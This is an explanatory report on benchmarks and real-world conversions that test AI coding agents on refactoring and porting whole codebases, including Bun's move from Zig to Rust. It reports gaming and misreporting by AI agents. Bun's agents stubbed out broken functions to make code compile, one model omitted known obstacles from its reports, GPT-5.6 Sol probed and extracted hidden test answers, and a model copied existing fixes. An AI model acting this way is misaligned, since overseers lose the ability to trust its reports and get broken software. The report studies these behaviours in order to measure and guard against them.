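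The newest scores are from *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, September 2026), which tested several inexpensive models on the same tasks. Its retrieval tool lets the agent search a code index that keeps whole functions together.

| Who did the tasks | Vague | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original study | 12% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 48% | 64% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash with retrieval | 56% | 74% | 86% |
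| Human developer, five minutes per task | – | 87% | – |

Gautam and colleagues also give 18 percent for GPT-4 on the short instructions, so that figure is uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Pro with retrieval had the best result in the later study, 89 percent. This is higher than the human developer's score, but the two aren't directly comparable because DeepSeek had the detailed instructions and the developer had only the short ones. The study ran each configuration once and left out the most expensive models.

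For these Python tasks, a pass means only that the code has the expected structure, although Ben Amor and colleagues write that their pass rates reflect changes that preserve behaviour. An agent could move a function to the right file, break it in the process and still pass. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a benchmark of Java refactorings written by developers, also compiles and tests the result, but its changes are small, averaging 1.1 files each.

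The tasks in *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) are closer in size to the insurer's job. They come from 100 real refactorings in six languages, which changed an average of 91.5 files and 2,605 lines. Each task comes with a set of rules, 81 on average, about code patterns that should appear or disappear. The score is the share of rules that the new code satisfies, or zero if the project's tests get worse. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 averaged 69.6 percent, and the other four models scored between 10.7 and 34.4 percent.

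The stronger models differed mainly in how often they preserved behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67 percent of the rules on average, but only 43 percent of its refactorings passed the tests, compared with 76 percent for GPT-5.2. Thillen and colleagues saw GPT-5.2 make individual edits where Sonnet ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project. The insurer's tester should watch for such commands, because they apply the same change to all twelve payment routines.

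### Deciding what to clean

The insurer would rather say "clean this up" than specify each refactoring. In *CodeTaste*, GPT-5.2's score fell from 69.6 to 7.9 percent when it was given only a general area to improve. The score rose to 15.1 percent when the agent first wrote a plan, and to 20.6 percent when a judge with access to the answer picked the best of several plans.

These low scores don't show that the agents chose badly, because the rules measure agreement with what one group of developers did. The descriptions average only 38 characters, so another competent engineer might also have chosen something else. The individual runs are more worrying, because some agents fixed a typo in a class name and ignored the wider problem, or added a layer that translated old names into new ones to avoid updating hundreds of files.

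An alternative is to add a known problem to clean code and see whether the agent removes it. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this 294 times in seven Python projects for *SmellBench*, and told the agents which files and which kind of code smell were involved. The best combination, Qwen Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that passed all its tests in 94 percent of cases. But a language model judging how well the smells had been removed gave it only 50.3 out of 100, compared with 96.6 for the original clean code. The models are from 2025 and had at most 20 minutes per task, so newer agents may do better, but the gap shows that passing the tests is weak evidence of how well an agent has removed a smell.

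The newest of these benchmarks is *RepoClean*, from November 2026. Yuan and colleagues took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, keeping only cases where the restored code made at least one test file fail. The 200 tasks require an agent to find and remove an average of 257 lines spread over about 16 files. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all tests on 23 percent of the tasks and removing an average of 76 percent of the obsolete lines.

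Agents clean up much less if nobody asks them to. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to repair the program on a set of 40 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol deleted 37 percent of the obsolete lines instead of 70 percent. The share of tasks on which all tests passed stayed at 15 percent. Deletion was also risky. Across the seven models, 115 runs broke something that had worked, and 72 of those also repaired something.

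Obsolete code in the insurer's system may be harder to find than these figures suggest, because most of it causes no failures for the agent to investigate. However, the claims system would still work if the agent left harmless code in place, whereas in *RepoClean* doing so can make the agent fail the whole task.

### Scoring by length of description

Kovačič and colleagues tried to score a refactoring without comparing it to a developer's choice. Their agents received several programs with similar functions and had to move the common code into a shared library. The simplest score would be the total length, but the shortest program is often unreadable. They therefore used description length, which measures how surprising a language model finds the code. For a library L and rewritten programs P₁ to Pₙ,

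description length = −log p(L) − log p(P₁ | L) − … − log p(Pₙ | L),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text, and p(P₁ | L) is its probability once the model has read the library. Short code scores well, and so does conventional code, because each word is easier to predict. A rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original gets an infinitely bad score.

The researchers also built a tool, Librarian, that produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the best score. On collections of 30 short contest programs, it reduced the description length to 53 percent of the original, but 38 percent of the library functions had only one caller. In a small trial, four judges' preferences between pairs of refactorings matched description length better than program size or complexity, but all four judges were members of the research team.

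Models did badly at refactoring larger programs. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini refactored collections of small and large repositories, the reported description lengths rose to between 120 and 910 percent of the original. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. Both models date from early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to current agents.

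The score also has a weakness when applied to a single system such as the insurer's. A language model can easily predict an exact copy of a passage it has already read. If all twelve payment routines are in one program, the second to twelfth may therefore add little to the description length, so merging them would improve the score only slightly. The tester should report ordinary duplication alongside this score.

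### What happens when agents extend their own code

Technical debt will return after a cleanup if the agents that maintain the system keep adding it. *SlopCodeBench* tests agents on extending their own code, with 36 problems and 196 steps in total. Each step starts a new conversation on the agent's existing code. The instructions describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code, then extends it to JavaScript and C++, and finally to Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

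None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test on 14.8 percent of the steps. Those tests include the ones from earlier steps, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. Counting only the tests for the new step, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the steps.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the series. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5 percent. In one series, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main routine from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, partly by repeating the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

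Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the repositories averaged 0.34 and 0.19. Erosion is the fairer comparison, because the verbosity score counts wasteful patterns that the researchers chose partly from habits they had seen in agents' code. The projects also differ, since the agents' programs were new and small and many of the repositories were established.

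Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the repositories, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of steps it solved also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Part of that fall may be luck, because the 14.8 percent comes from the best of the model's runs. With the instruction, most of the models tested started with better code, but its quality still declined from step to step.

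The evidence on agents' effects in real repositories is weaker. Orlanski and colleagues could compare 321 of the 473 repositories before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common. Median erosion rose by 0.014 and verbosity by 0.002, and 59 percent of the repositories became more eroded. They consider this consistent with a small effect of AI, but they did not identify which changes AI had helped to write, and code often erodes with age anyway. A stronger study would compare projects that adopted agents with similar projects that did not, over the same months.

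### The later-change test

These measures don't show whether the insurer's next change will be cheaper. To test that directly, the insurer can keep the old codebase alongside the cleaned one, request the same changes on both, and compare the cost and the number of errors.

The refactoring benchmarks generally end once the code has been cleaned. Kovačič and colleagues also checked whether libraries helped a model solve new problems. GPT-3.5 solved 69.9 percent of simple drawing tasks with their libraries, compared with 49.3 percent with libraries from an earlier method. This compares two ways of cleaning code, not cleaned code with the original. Pan and colleagues gave agents the same later tasks on two versions of a codebase, but neither version was a cleaned copy of the other. These experiments show that it is feasible to test whether cleaning an old system helps with later work, but they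 don't show whether it does.

Both versions must behave identically at the start, because a new fault in the cleaned version could make it do badly for reasons unrelated to its structure. If the cleaning agent also wrote a guide to the code, the tester should supply an equivalent guide to the old version, because the guide alone can make the cleaned version do better.

The result can depend on which changes the tester requests. Raising the standard deductible takes one edit in the merged routine but twelve in the old code, where an agent could miss a copy. But a new rule for boats alone is probably safer in the old code, where a mistake can affect only boats. The tester should therefore take the requests from the insurer's real plans, finalize the list before the cleaning starts, and hide it from the cleaning agent, which could otherwise prepare the code for exactly those requests.

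Each change should go to a new agent that did not do the cleaning, with the same harness and budget for both versions. If people will also maintain the system, some of the changes should go to engineers. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20 to 15 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, takes about 900 independent runs on each version. A fall from 30 to 10 percent takes only about 60. Repeating one change 900 times would not be enough, because the result would apply only to that change.

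The comparison should also include the cost of the cleaning. If the cleaning costs $8,000 and makes each later change $80 cheaper, the insurer breaks even after 100 changes. Even cleaning that works perfectly may not be worth doing on a system the insurer plans to replace next year.

### Whether agents need tidy code

Some of the old reasons for tidy code matter less if agents do the maintenance. An agent can search 400,000 lines for copies in seconds, and editing twelve of them is not a burden. Separate copies also limit the damage from a bad edit. Results from Pan and colleagues and from Cuadron and Gupta fit this view, since agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code when both passed every test. In *SlopCodeBench*, asking agents for cleaner code did not raise the share of steps they solved, although the instruction may have distracted them from the tests.

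Thillen and colleagues take the opposite view, citing larger projects. Agents building a web browser eventually stalled because they could not extend their own code. Claude agents wrote a C compiler that worked, but a critic found its code rigid and lacking the abstractions a person would have used. Neither project had a tidier version for comparison, so size alone may have caused these problems.

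Changes spread over many files also seem harder for agents. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on *RepoClean* fell as the obsolete code spanned more files. If that holds for other work, merging the payment routines would help agents by keeping a change in one place. Splitting a long routine that they already handle well might not help them. Duplicated code also makes agents more expensive to run, because they have more tokens to read.

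Most of the evidence that agents can ignore code structure comes from small programs, so it would be risky to assume that they can cope with any amount of technical debt in a system of 400,000 lines. The insurer also has to explain its payments to customers and regulators, so some of its staff must be able to read the payment rules even if they never edit them.

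## Conversions of production systems and what people still did

Several companies have used agents to convert software that their customers depend on, and their reports serve as informal results for the whole-codebase test. These systems are often larger than the ones in benchmarks, and real users find faults that test suites miss. However, the company that owned the system usually chose it, ran the conversion and wrote the report, with no hidden tests held by outsiders. The reports often mention human help only in passing, so readers have to infer how much there was.

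At the start of 2025, people still took part in nearly every step. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, published that January, describes changing identification numbers in Google's advertising software from 32 to 64 bits. Engineers located the code to change, a model proposed edits, automated tests checked them, and engineers corrected the failures before the code's owners reviewed the result. The model wrote about 80 percent of the modifications, and the engineers estimated the work took half as long as it would have by hand. The project repeated one narrow change across a huge codebase, whereas the conversions of 2026 replaced whole programs.

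### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing memory caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company whose model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did much of the work.

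Sumner made the design decisions that a whole-codebase test would leave to the agent. He had the agents translate everything at once, because a gradual move would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. He also asked for a literal translation so that his team would recognise its own code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before the agents translated all 1,448.

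About 50 workflows (automated loops that assign tasks to agents) did the rest, with up to 64 agents running at once. One agent translated a file, two reviewed the result, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers did not see the translator's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the new code, which compiled without errors, released a block of memory while a library was still using it.

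The first complete translation did not work. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked on the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and on May 14 the whole suite passed on all six platforms. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they can run on either version of Bun. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

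About two minutes into the main run, the agents began undoing each other's work with version-control commands, and Sumner had their instructions changed. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting the process. Before merging the code, he checked that the tests were really running and compared much of the new code with the old.

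This puts him closest to the collaborator level on the scale of human help, although he avoided fixing code by hand. Nobody knows whether the agents would have recovered without him.

### What broke, and what critics said

By July 8, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old program added a file to a list inside a check that ran in every build. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version that users get, so that version never added the file. As a result, a function that updates web pages during development worked in developers' own builds but sometimes failed for users. A tester should therefore run the hidden tests on the exact build that will go into service.

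Another regression occurred because an agent left a temporary value in the code, setting the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. The test suite had more than a million checks but did not catch the error.

The first stable version in Rust came out on August 20, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). The translation took 11 days, and the stable release came 14 weeks after the merge. The team also added functions in those weeks, so the port doesn't account for the whole delay. It also ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began testing every parser continuously with generated inputs. Anthropic's Claude Code had used the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently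 confirmed part of this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program.

The new version also fixed old faults. When Sumner built the same small project 2,000 times in one process, the old Bun used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB. The database company Prisma had found that Bun's database connection pool stopped working after a paused machine resumed, because it still counted dead connections as live. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled the company's failure cases perfectly.

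Later releases fixed many more issues. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) listed 202 on September 4, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) listed 166 on October 10. These totals cover the whole product, including faults and missing functions that may predate the port, so they don't measure the port's defects. The figure of 19 is incomplete because it dates from six weeks before the stable release.

The sharpest technical criticism came from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and so has a stake in the matter. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be trusted to check a million unreviewed lines of Rust. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since agents reviewed every line and Sumner read many of them. But the argument is sound for faults in behaviour the tests don't cover, such as the 19 regressions. The suite is better evidence that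 ordinary functions still work after the conversion. Kelley also attributes the speed gains to a compiler setting that Zig already supported, and some of the reduction in file size to work unrelated to Rust. He concedes that he had not believed the technology could do such a conversion.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that some critics claimed the developers had changed tests to let the Rust version pass. Sumner said that no tests were skipped or deleted, but this doesn't rule out weaker checks in the tests that remained. An outsider could settle the question by running the original test files on the new version.

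The remaining doubts are about maintenance. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint written shortly before the stable release, Bun user Piirainen counts over 5,000 open pull requests. In one month, an automated account made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. Piirainen also argues that the amount of "unsafe" code, where Rust's compiler does not fully check memory use, undermines the reason for the port. Sumner says that unsafe code makes up about 4 percent of the Rust code and that most of the unsafe blocks are single lines that connect to C or C++ libraries. He expects the share to fall as the team moves away from the literal translation. Hong and colleagues' audit rejected some C-to-Rust translations for being too literal, so it might have rejected this one too.

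### GitHub and LaunchDarkly

GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises an account by Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The new version has over 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team, and used about $120,000 of tokens and roughly three weeks of his time. Toub estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. GitHub sells Copilot, so it benefits from a good result. The summary does not describe the tests or list faults found after release.

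Unlike Bun, GitHub converted one component at a time in the main codebase and shipped 135 releases during the conversion. If a new component failed, the engineers had only one recent change to investigate. The drawback is that old and new code have to work together for months.

Bun's port cost about 31 cents per original line. At that rate, converting the insurer's 400,000 lines would cost about $123,000. This is more than the $80,000 estimated from the compiler experiment, and it excludes the engineers' time.

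LaunchDarkly, which sells a tool for switching software features on and off, came closest to testing unattended work on a legacy codebase. The conference talk *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026) describes rewriting 66,000 lines behind the screens where customers choose who sees a feature. The code had built up more than twelve years of technical debt, and a team had recently given up trying to change one menu. The company gave the project six weeks and a budget of $10,000 for model use. Two of its longest-serving engineers led the work, and the company had been improving its tests and instructions for agents for about a year beforehand.

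Davis, one of the two, expected to finish in four weeks and spent part of that time building a system to run the agents without supervision. When he asked agents to list everything the old screens did, they said they had finished, but found more each time he asked them to check. He also realized he was perfecting the system that controlled the agents instead of rewriting the screens. He gave up on autonomy and steered the agents through one phase at a time, and the 22 planned phases grew to 34.

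By week eight, the team had spent about $7,000 and produced 39,000 lines of new code. LaunchDarkly's own staff were using the new screens and still finding small inconsistencies, but customers did not have them yet. The figures of six weeks and $10,000 therefore describe the plan, not a completed conversion. Davis concluded that he got much better results by staying involved. If he did it again, he would rely more on the old code and less on written specifications.

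### A Visual Basic system with no feedback

Researchers in Brazil and Canada tried an unattended conversion on a smaller scale. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon took 12 features from a system for managing shopping malls. The system is more than twenty years old and written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, moved each feature to C#, a newer language, in a single session. Alves, who maintains the old system, supervised but gave no feedback.

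Before the sessions, he listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. Afterwards, he checked whether the new code reproduced each one and compared what the two versions stored in the database. The sessions took 59 minutes and cost $50.29 in total.

| Complexity of feature | Features | Rules and operations reproduced | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% | $1.66 |
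| Medium | 4 | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | $10.23 |
| All | 12 | 70% | $4.19 |

In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent had left something out, and in the other six its code did the wrong thing. For example, the old purchasing feature emails the people who must approve a request and holds it until they act. The new version saved the request but never sent the email. The agent did best when rules were in one well-organised file, and often missed rules scattered among the code for buttons and forms. A conversion could drop the insurer's two-day hold in the same way.

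These results are a poor estimate of the highest score an agent could reach. The agent spent under five minutes per feature on average, had one attempt at each, and ran on a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The same person ran the sessions and judged the results, and only two features were highly complex. But the study reports failures in more detail than any of the companies do.

### Akka's 65 ports

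Akka, which sells a toolkit for building software with agents, claims in *We Ported 65 OSS Projects With AI* that agents can completely rewrite software unattended and pass the original's tests. The figure of 65 projects overstates the work, because the agents ported at most 10 percent of each open-source project. The ported portions of 64 projects totaled 61,835 lines, an average of under 1,000 per project.

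The agents fully ported only ten projects, which totaled 280,837 lines and took about 95 hours. The claim about these ports is the stronger one, because the largest project had 63,053 lines and Akka's rules required the agents to work without people. If a function was unclear, an agent had to run the original project's tests to find out what it did.

Akka counted a port as complete only if the original's unit and integration tests passed. Most unit tests call inner functions that may not survive a port, so the result depends on how the agents adapted those tests. Akka also compared answers from the old and new versions of the slices. In four of its five categories of project, the two versions agreed on an average of 96.8 to 98.8 percent of cases. Some ports that met Akka's standard therefore still gave different answers, and an insurer could not accept a difference on 2 percent of claims.

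In the smallest of the full ports, the agents reduced pocket-id, a program for managing logins, from 43,992 lines to 3,896. Akka's toolkit supplies storage and other services that the original had to include, which may explain much of the reduction, but missing functions would also shorten the code. Akka put the ports on GitHub with instructions for rerunning the tests. An independent audit of two or three full ports would be more useful than another fifty slices.

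### Where people stepped in

| Conversion | Before the run | During the run | Afterwards | Nearest level of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, advertising IDs | Engineers located the code to change | Engineers corrected failed edits | Code owners reviewed changes | Operator |
| LaunchDarkly, screens | Engineers prepared the code and planned phases | Engineers steered each phase | Staff used it and found faults | Operator |
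| GitHub, Copilot runtime | Team chose to port by component | One engineer drove most of the work | Team shipped it in stages | Collaborator, as far as the summary shows |
| Bun | Sumner set the approach and translation rules | Sumner monitored output and changed instructions | Sumner read code and checked the tests | Collaborator |
| Visual Basic 6 features | Alves selected features; the target design was fixed | Alves watched and gave no feedback | Alves compared rules and data | Observer |
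| Akka, ten full ports | Staff selected projects and built the harness | Nobody, according to Akka | Automated tests and review | Observer, as claimed |

Only the two cases at the observer level ran without help. One reproduced less than half of the rules and operations in its complex features, and the evidence for the other comes from its vendor. People guided every conversion in the table known to have reached users, as well as Mistral's port of the Fortran simulator.

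### From finished code to live service

When the insurer's agent reports that the port is done, the insurer can first run the old and new systems side by side. Both receive every live claim, but the insurer uses only the old system's results, and the new system sends its payments to a stand-in for the bank. This works like replay, except that the claims are new, so the agent can't have fitted its code to them. Once the systems produce different results for a claim, their databases differ too, which may cause later differences. The agent has to trace each difference to its cause.

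The next step is gradual release, in which the new system handles a small share of real claims. LaunchDarkly put its new screens behind a switch and gave them to staff first, and Bun offered a test version before the stable one. A small share limits the damage but means rare faults take longer to appear. If a fault affects one claim in 2,000 and the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, it would appear about once every 200 days in a release to 1 percent of claims, and about every four days at 50 percent. The insurer should therefore decide beforehand how long each stage lasts and which differences will stop the release.

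Moving stored data may be the hardest part. Copying fifteen years of records can take hours, and staff keep entering claims in the meantime. The agent can copy the records, apply the changes made since the copy began, and compare totals before switching over. Some old records may also break rules that the new database enforces, such as a claim dated February 30. The published conversions offer little evidence about this step because LaunchDarkly rewrote screens, Bun is a tool rather than a store of records, and Alves and colleagues deliberately kept the old database.

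Rollback, or returning to the old system if the new one fails, is easy until the new system accepts its first claim. After that, the old system lacks the latest records unless the new one also writes them back in the old format. Rollback also can't recall a payment that the bank has already made. The agent can rehearse the whole switch on copies of both systems while the tester replays recorded requests and causes a fault halfway through. The tester should report wrong payments, lost claims and minutes of downtime, and whether the agent noticed the fault and rolled back soon enough.

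Fault-diagnosis benchmarks test part of this work. *ITBench*, which IBM researchers and others introduced in February 2025, includes scenarios in which an agent gets the logs and measurements of a running system and has to find and repair a planted fault. In the first published results, agents resolved 13.8 percent of these scenarios. Those agents ran on models older than any in the 2026 conversions, so the score is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

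Diagnosis during a port also differs from diagnosis in such a benchmark. The insurer's agent can send a failing claim to the old system and see the correct answer, which makes many faults easier to locate. But it may overlook its own mistakes. To check for this, the tester could give some of the failures to a second agent that took no part in the port and compare how often each agent finds the cause.

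### Conversions that nobody reports

Owners have little reason to publish a failed conversion, so the reported cases probably make agents look more reliable than they are. The real success and publication rates are unknown, but suppose 100 companies attempt a conversion and 20 succeed. If half of the successful companies publish a report but only 5 percent of the others do, readers will see ten successes and four failures. About 71 percent of the reports would then describe a success, although 80 percent of the attempts had failed.

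The known cases show how failures can go unreported. Sumner began with a one-week experiment that he did not expect to work, and in early May he was still suggesting that the new code might never become part of Bun. If the experiment had failed, there would probably have been no detailed account with costs and test counts, although Bun's code is public and outsiders had already noticed the attempt. A company with private code could drop such an experiment without anyone outside knowing. Davis looked for other companies that had tried unattended development on old business software and found none, perhaps because few had tried or because those that had did not report it.

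Most of the reports also come from companies with something to sell, and several sell agents or the tools around them. This affects which details the reports include, though it doesn't make them false. Nearly all of them give costs and completion times, but only Bun's gives a count of regressions.

Most of the published company conversions succeeded, whereas only 28 of 520 ports were accepted in SWE Refactor Bench. Human guidance and the benchmark's stricter scoring explain some of this difference, but selective publication may also explain a good deal of it. LaunchDarkly's talk is less open to this problem than most because the company gave it in week eight, before anyone knew whether the rewrite would reach customers. Other owners could reduce the problem further by announcing the system, the budget and the planned release date before the agents start.

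## Deciding whether the result passes

An owner who announces a test in advance should publish the pass rule too, because a judge who has already seen a good-looking port may be tempted to excuse its faults. Suppose the insurer's agent reports after nine days that the port is finished. The judge first confirms that the old stack is gone, since the port is incomplete until then. The judge then runs the hidden tests on the build that will go into service, has experienced engineers review the code, and searches the logs for anything the agent did without permission. The tester repeats the whole run to find out whether the agent could do it again.

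The agent's own report can't replace any of these steps. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work (quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR published a study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38 percent of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge (accept into the main code) as it stood.

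METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each change. The four of the 15 changes that had passed every test still needed about 26 minutes, a third of the time the developers had spent on the whole job. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one got its main function wrong. The time estimates are rough because the staff made them by comparing each change with the developers' version, without the developers taking part.

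For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without being told which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes they accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50. The corrected scores still averaged 24 points below the models' test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

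The models had only one attempt, while developers usually get comments and a chance to respond, so the study was harder on the models than normal practice in that respect. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made it easier. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may write code that maintainers like better. Test scores rose faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the leading models, so the study can't show whether the gap is widening.

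In practice, projects merge most agent-written changes. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 such changes from mid-2025, about 80 percent of which were merged. This is consistent with METR's result, because in 79 percent of cases a single developer read the agent's code and made any necessary fixes before merging it. The researchers did not track how many merged changes later caused problems.

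The insurer's reviewers can't read all 400,000 lines of the port, which would take 800 hours at 500 lines an hour. They could read all of the payment code and a random sample of the rest, mixed with code that the insurer's staff wrote for other systems in the same language. Without the staff's code for comparison, the insurer wouldn't know whether a 65 percent acceptance rate reflects bad code or strict reviewers.

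The reviewers should also agree on written criteria before the run, which makes it harder for a reviewer to reject code on taste alone. For FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition published in June 2026, more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building tasks and writing criteria for whether they would merge a solution, according to AI Beat (2026).

### Errors in the tests

When a port fails a hidden test, the test itself may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4 percent of the 138.

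In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked functionality that the problem description didn't ask for. For example, one project had fixed three faults in a single change, and the benchmark described only one but tested all three.

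The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4 percent. The 82 known flawed problems still make up about 16 percent of the 500, enough to distort a comparison between models that score around 80 percent. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled from the project's later release notes a setting that the tests required but the description left out. A high score on flawed tests can therefore be a sign of contamination.

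OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a mostly automated review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4 percent) to be broken, while engineers judged 249 (34.1 percent) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an unfinished solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

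The best models had reached 80.3 percent on those 731 tasks. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70 percent, so the models must have passed some broken tasks through weak tests, memory, lucky guesses or copied answers.

Overly strict tests are less likely to be a problem for the insurer's port, because the expected answers come from the old system and the tests use only its outer boundary. The risk is greater for new functions and cleanups, where someone has to decide what counts as correct. Because scoring is all-or-nothing, a perfect port fails if even one of 5,000 hidden tests is wrong.

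The tester therefore needs a way to appeal, but an agent's supporters will dispute only the tests it failed, so appeals can raise its score but never lower it. To counter this bias, the judge can have engineers examine a random sample of passed tests as closely as the failed ones. If they remove or correct a test, the judge should rescore every run with the revised set of tests.

### What cheating does to a score

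When evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR was estimating the model's 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The estimate varied enormously depending on how METR counted the cheating.

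| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about a day and a half. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

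An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 40 percent, but leaves only five attempts to judge from. Test suites have few very long tasks, so reclassifying a handful of them can push the estimated time horizon beyond the range the suite can measure.

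For an owner, cheating should count as failure because it doesn't produce working software, but an agent that cheats might still have been able to do the job without cheating. Cursor's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that 63 percent of the model's successes came from finding the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell 14 points, from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The copied fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so if the block affected only those tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of them without copying.

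The best response to a loophole is therefore to close it and rerun the test, while still publishing the first result. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories. The insurer's tester can check for copying by searching the logs for any access to the scoring material, an existing port or the old program. The instructions should state what is off limits, because METR believes a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

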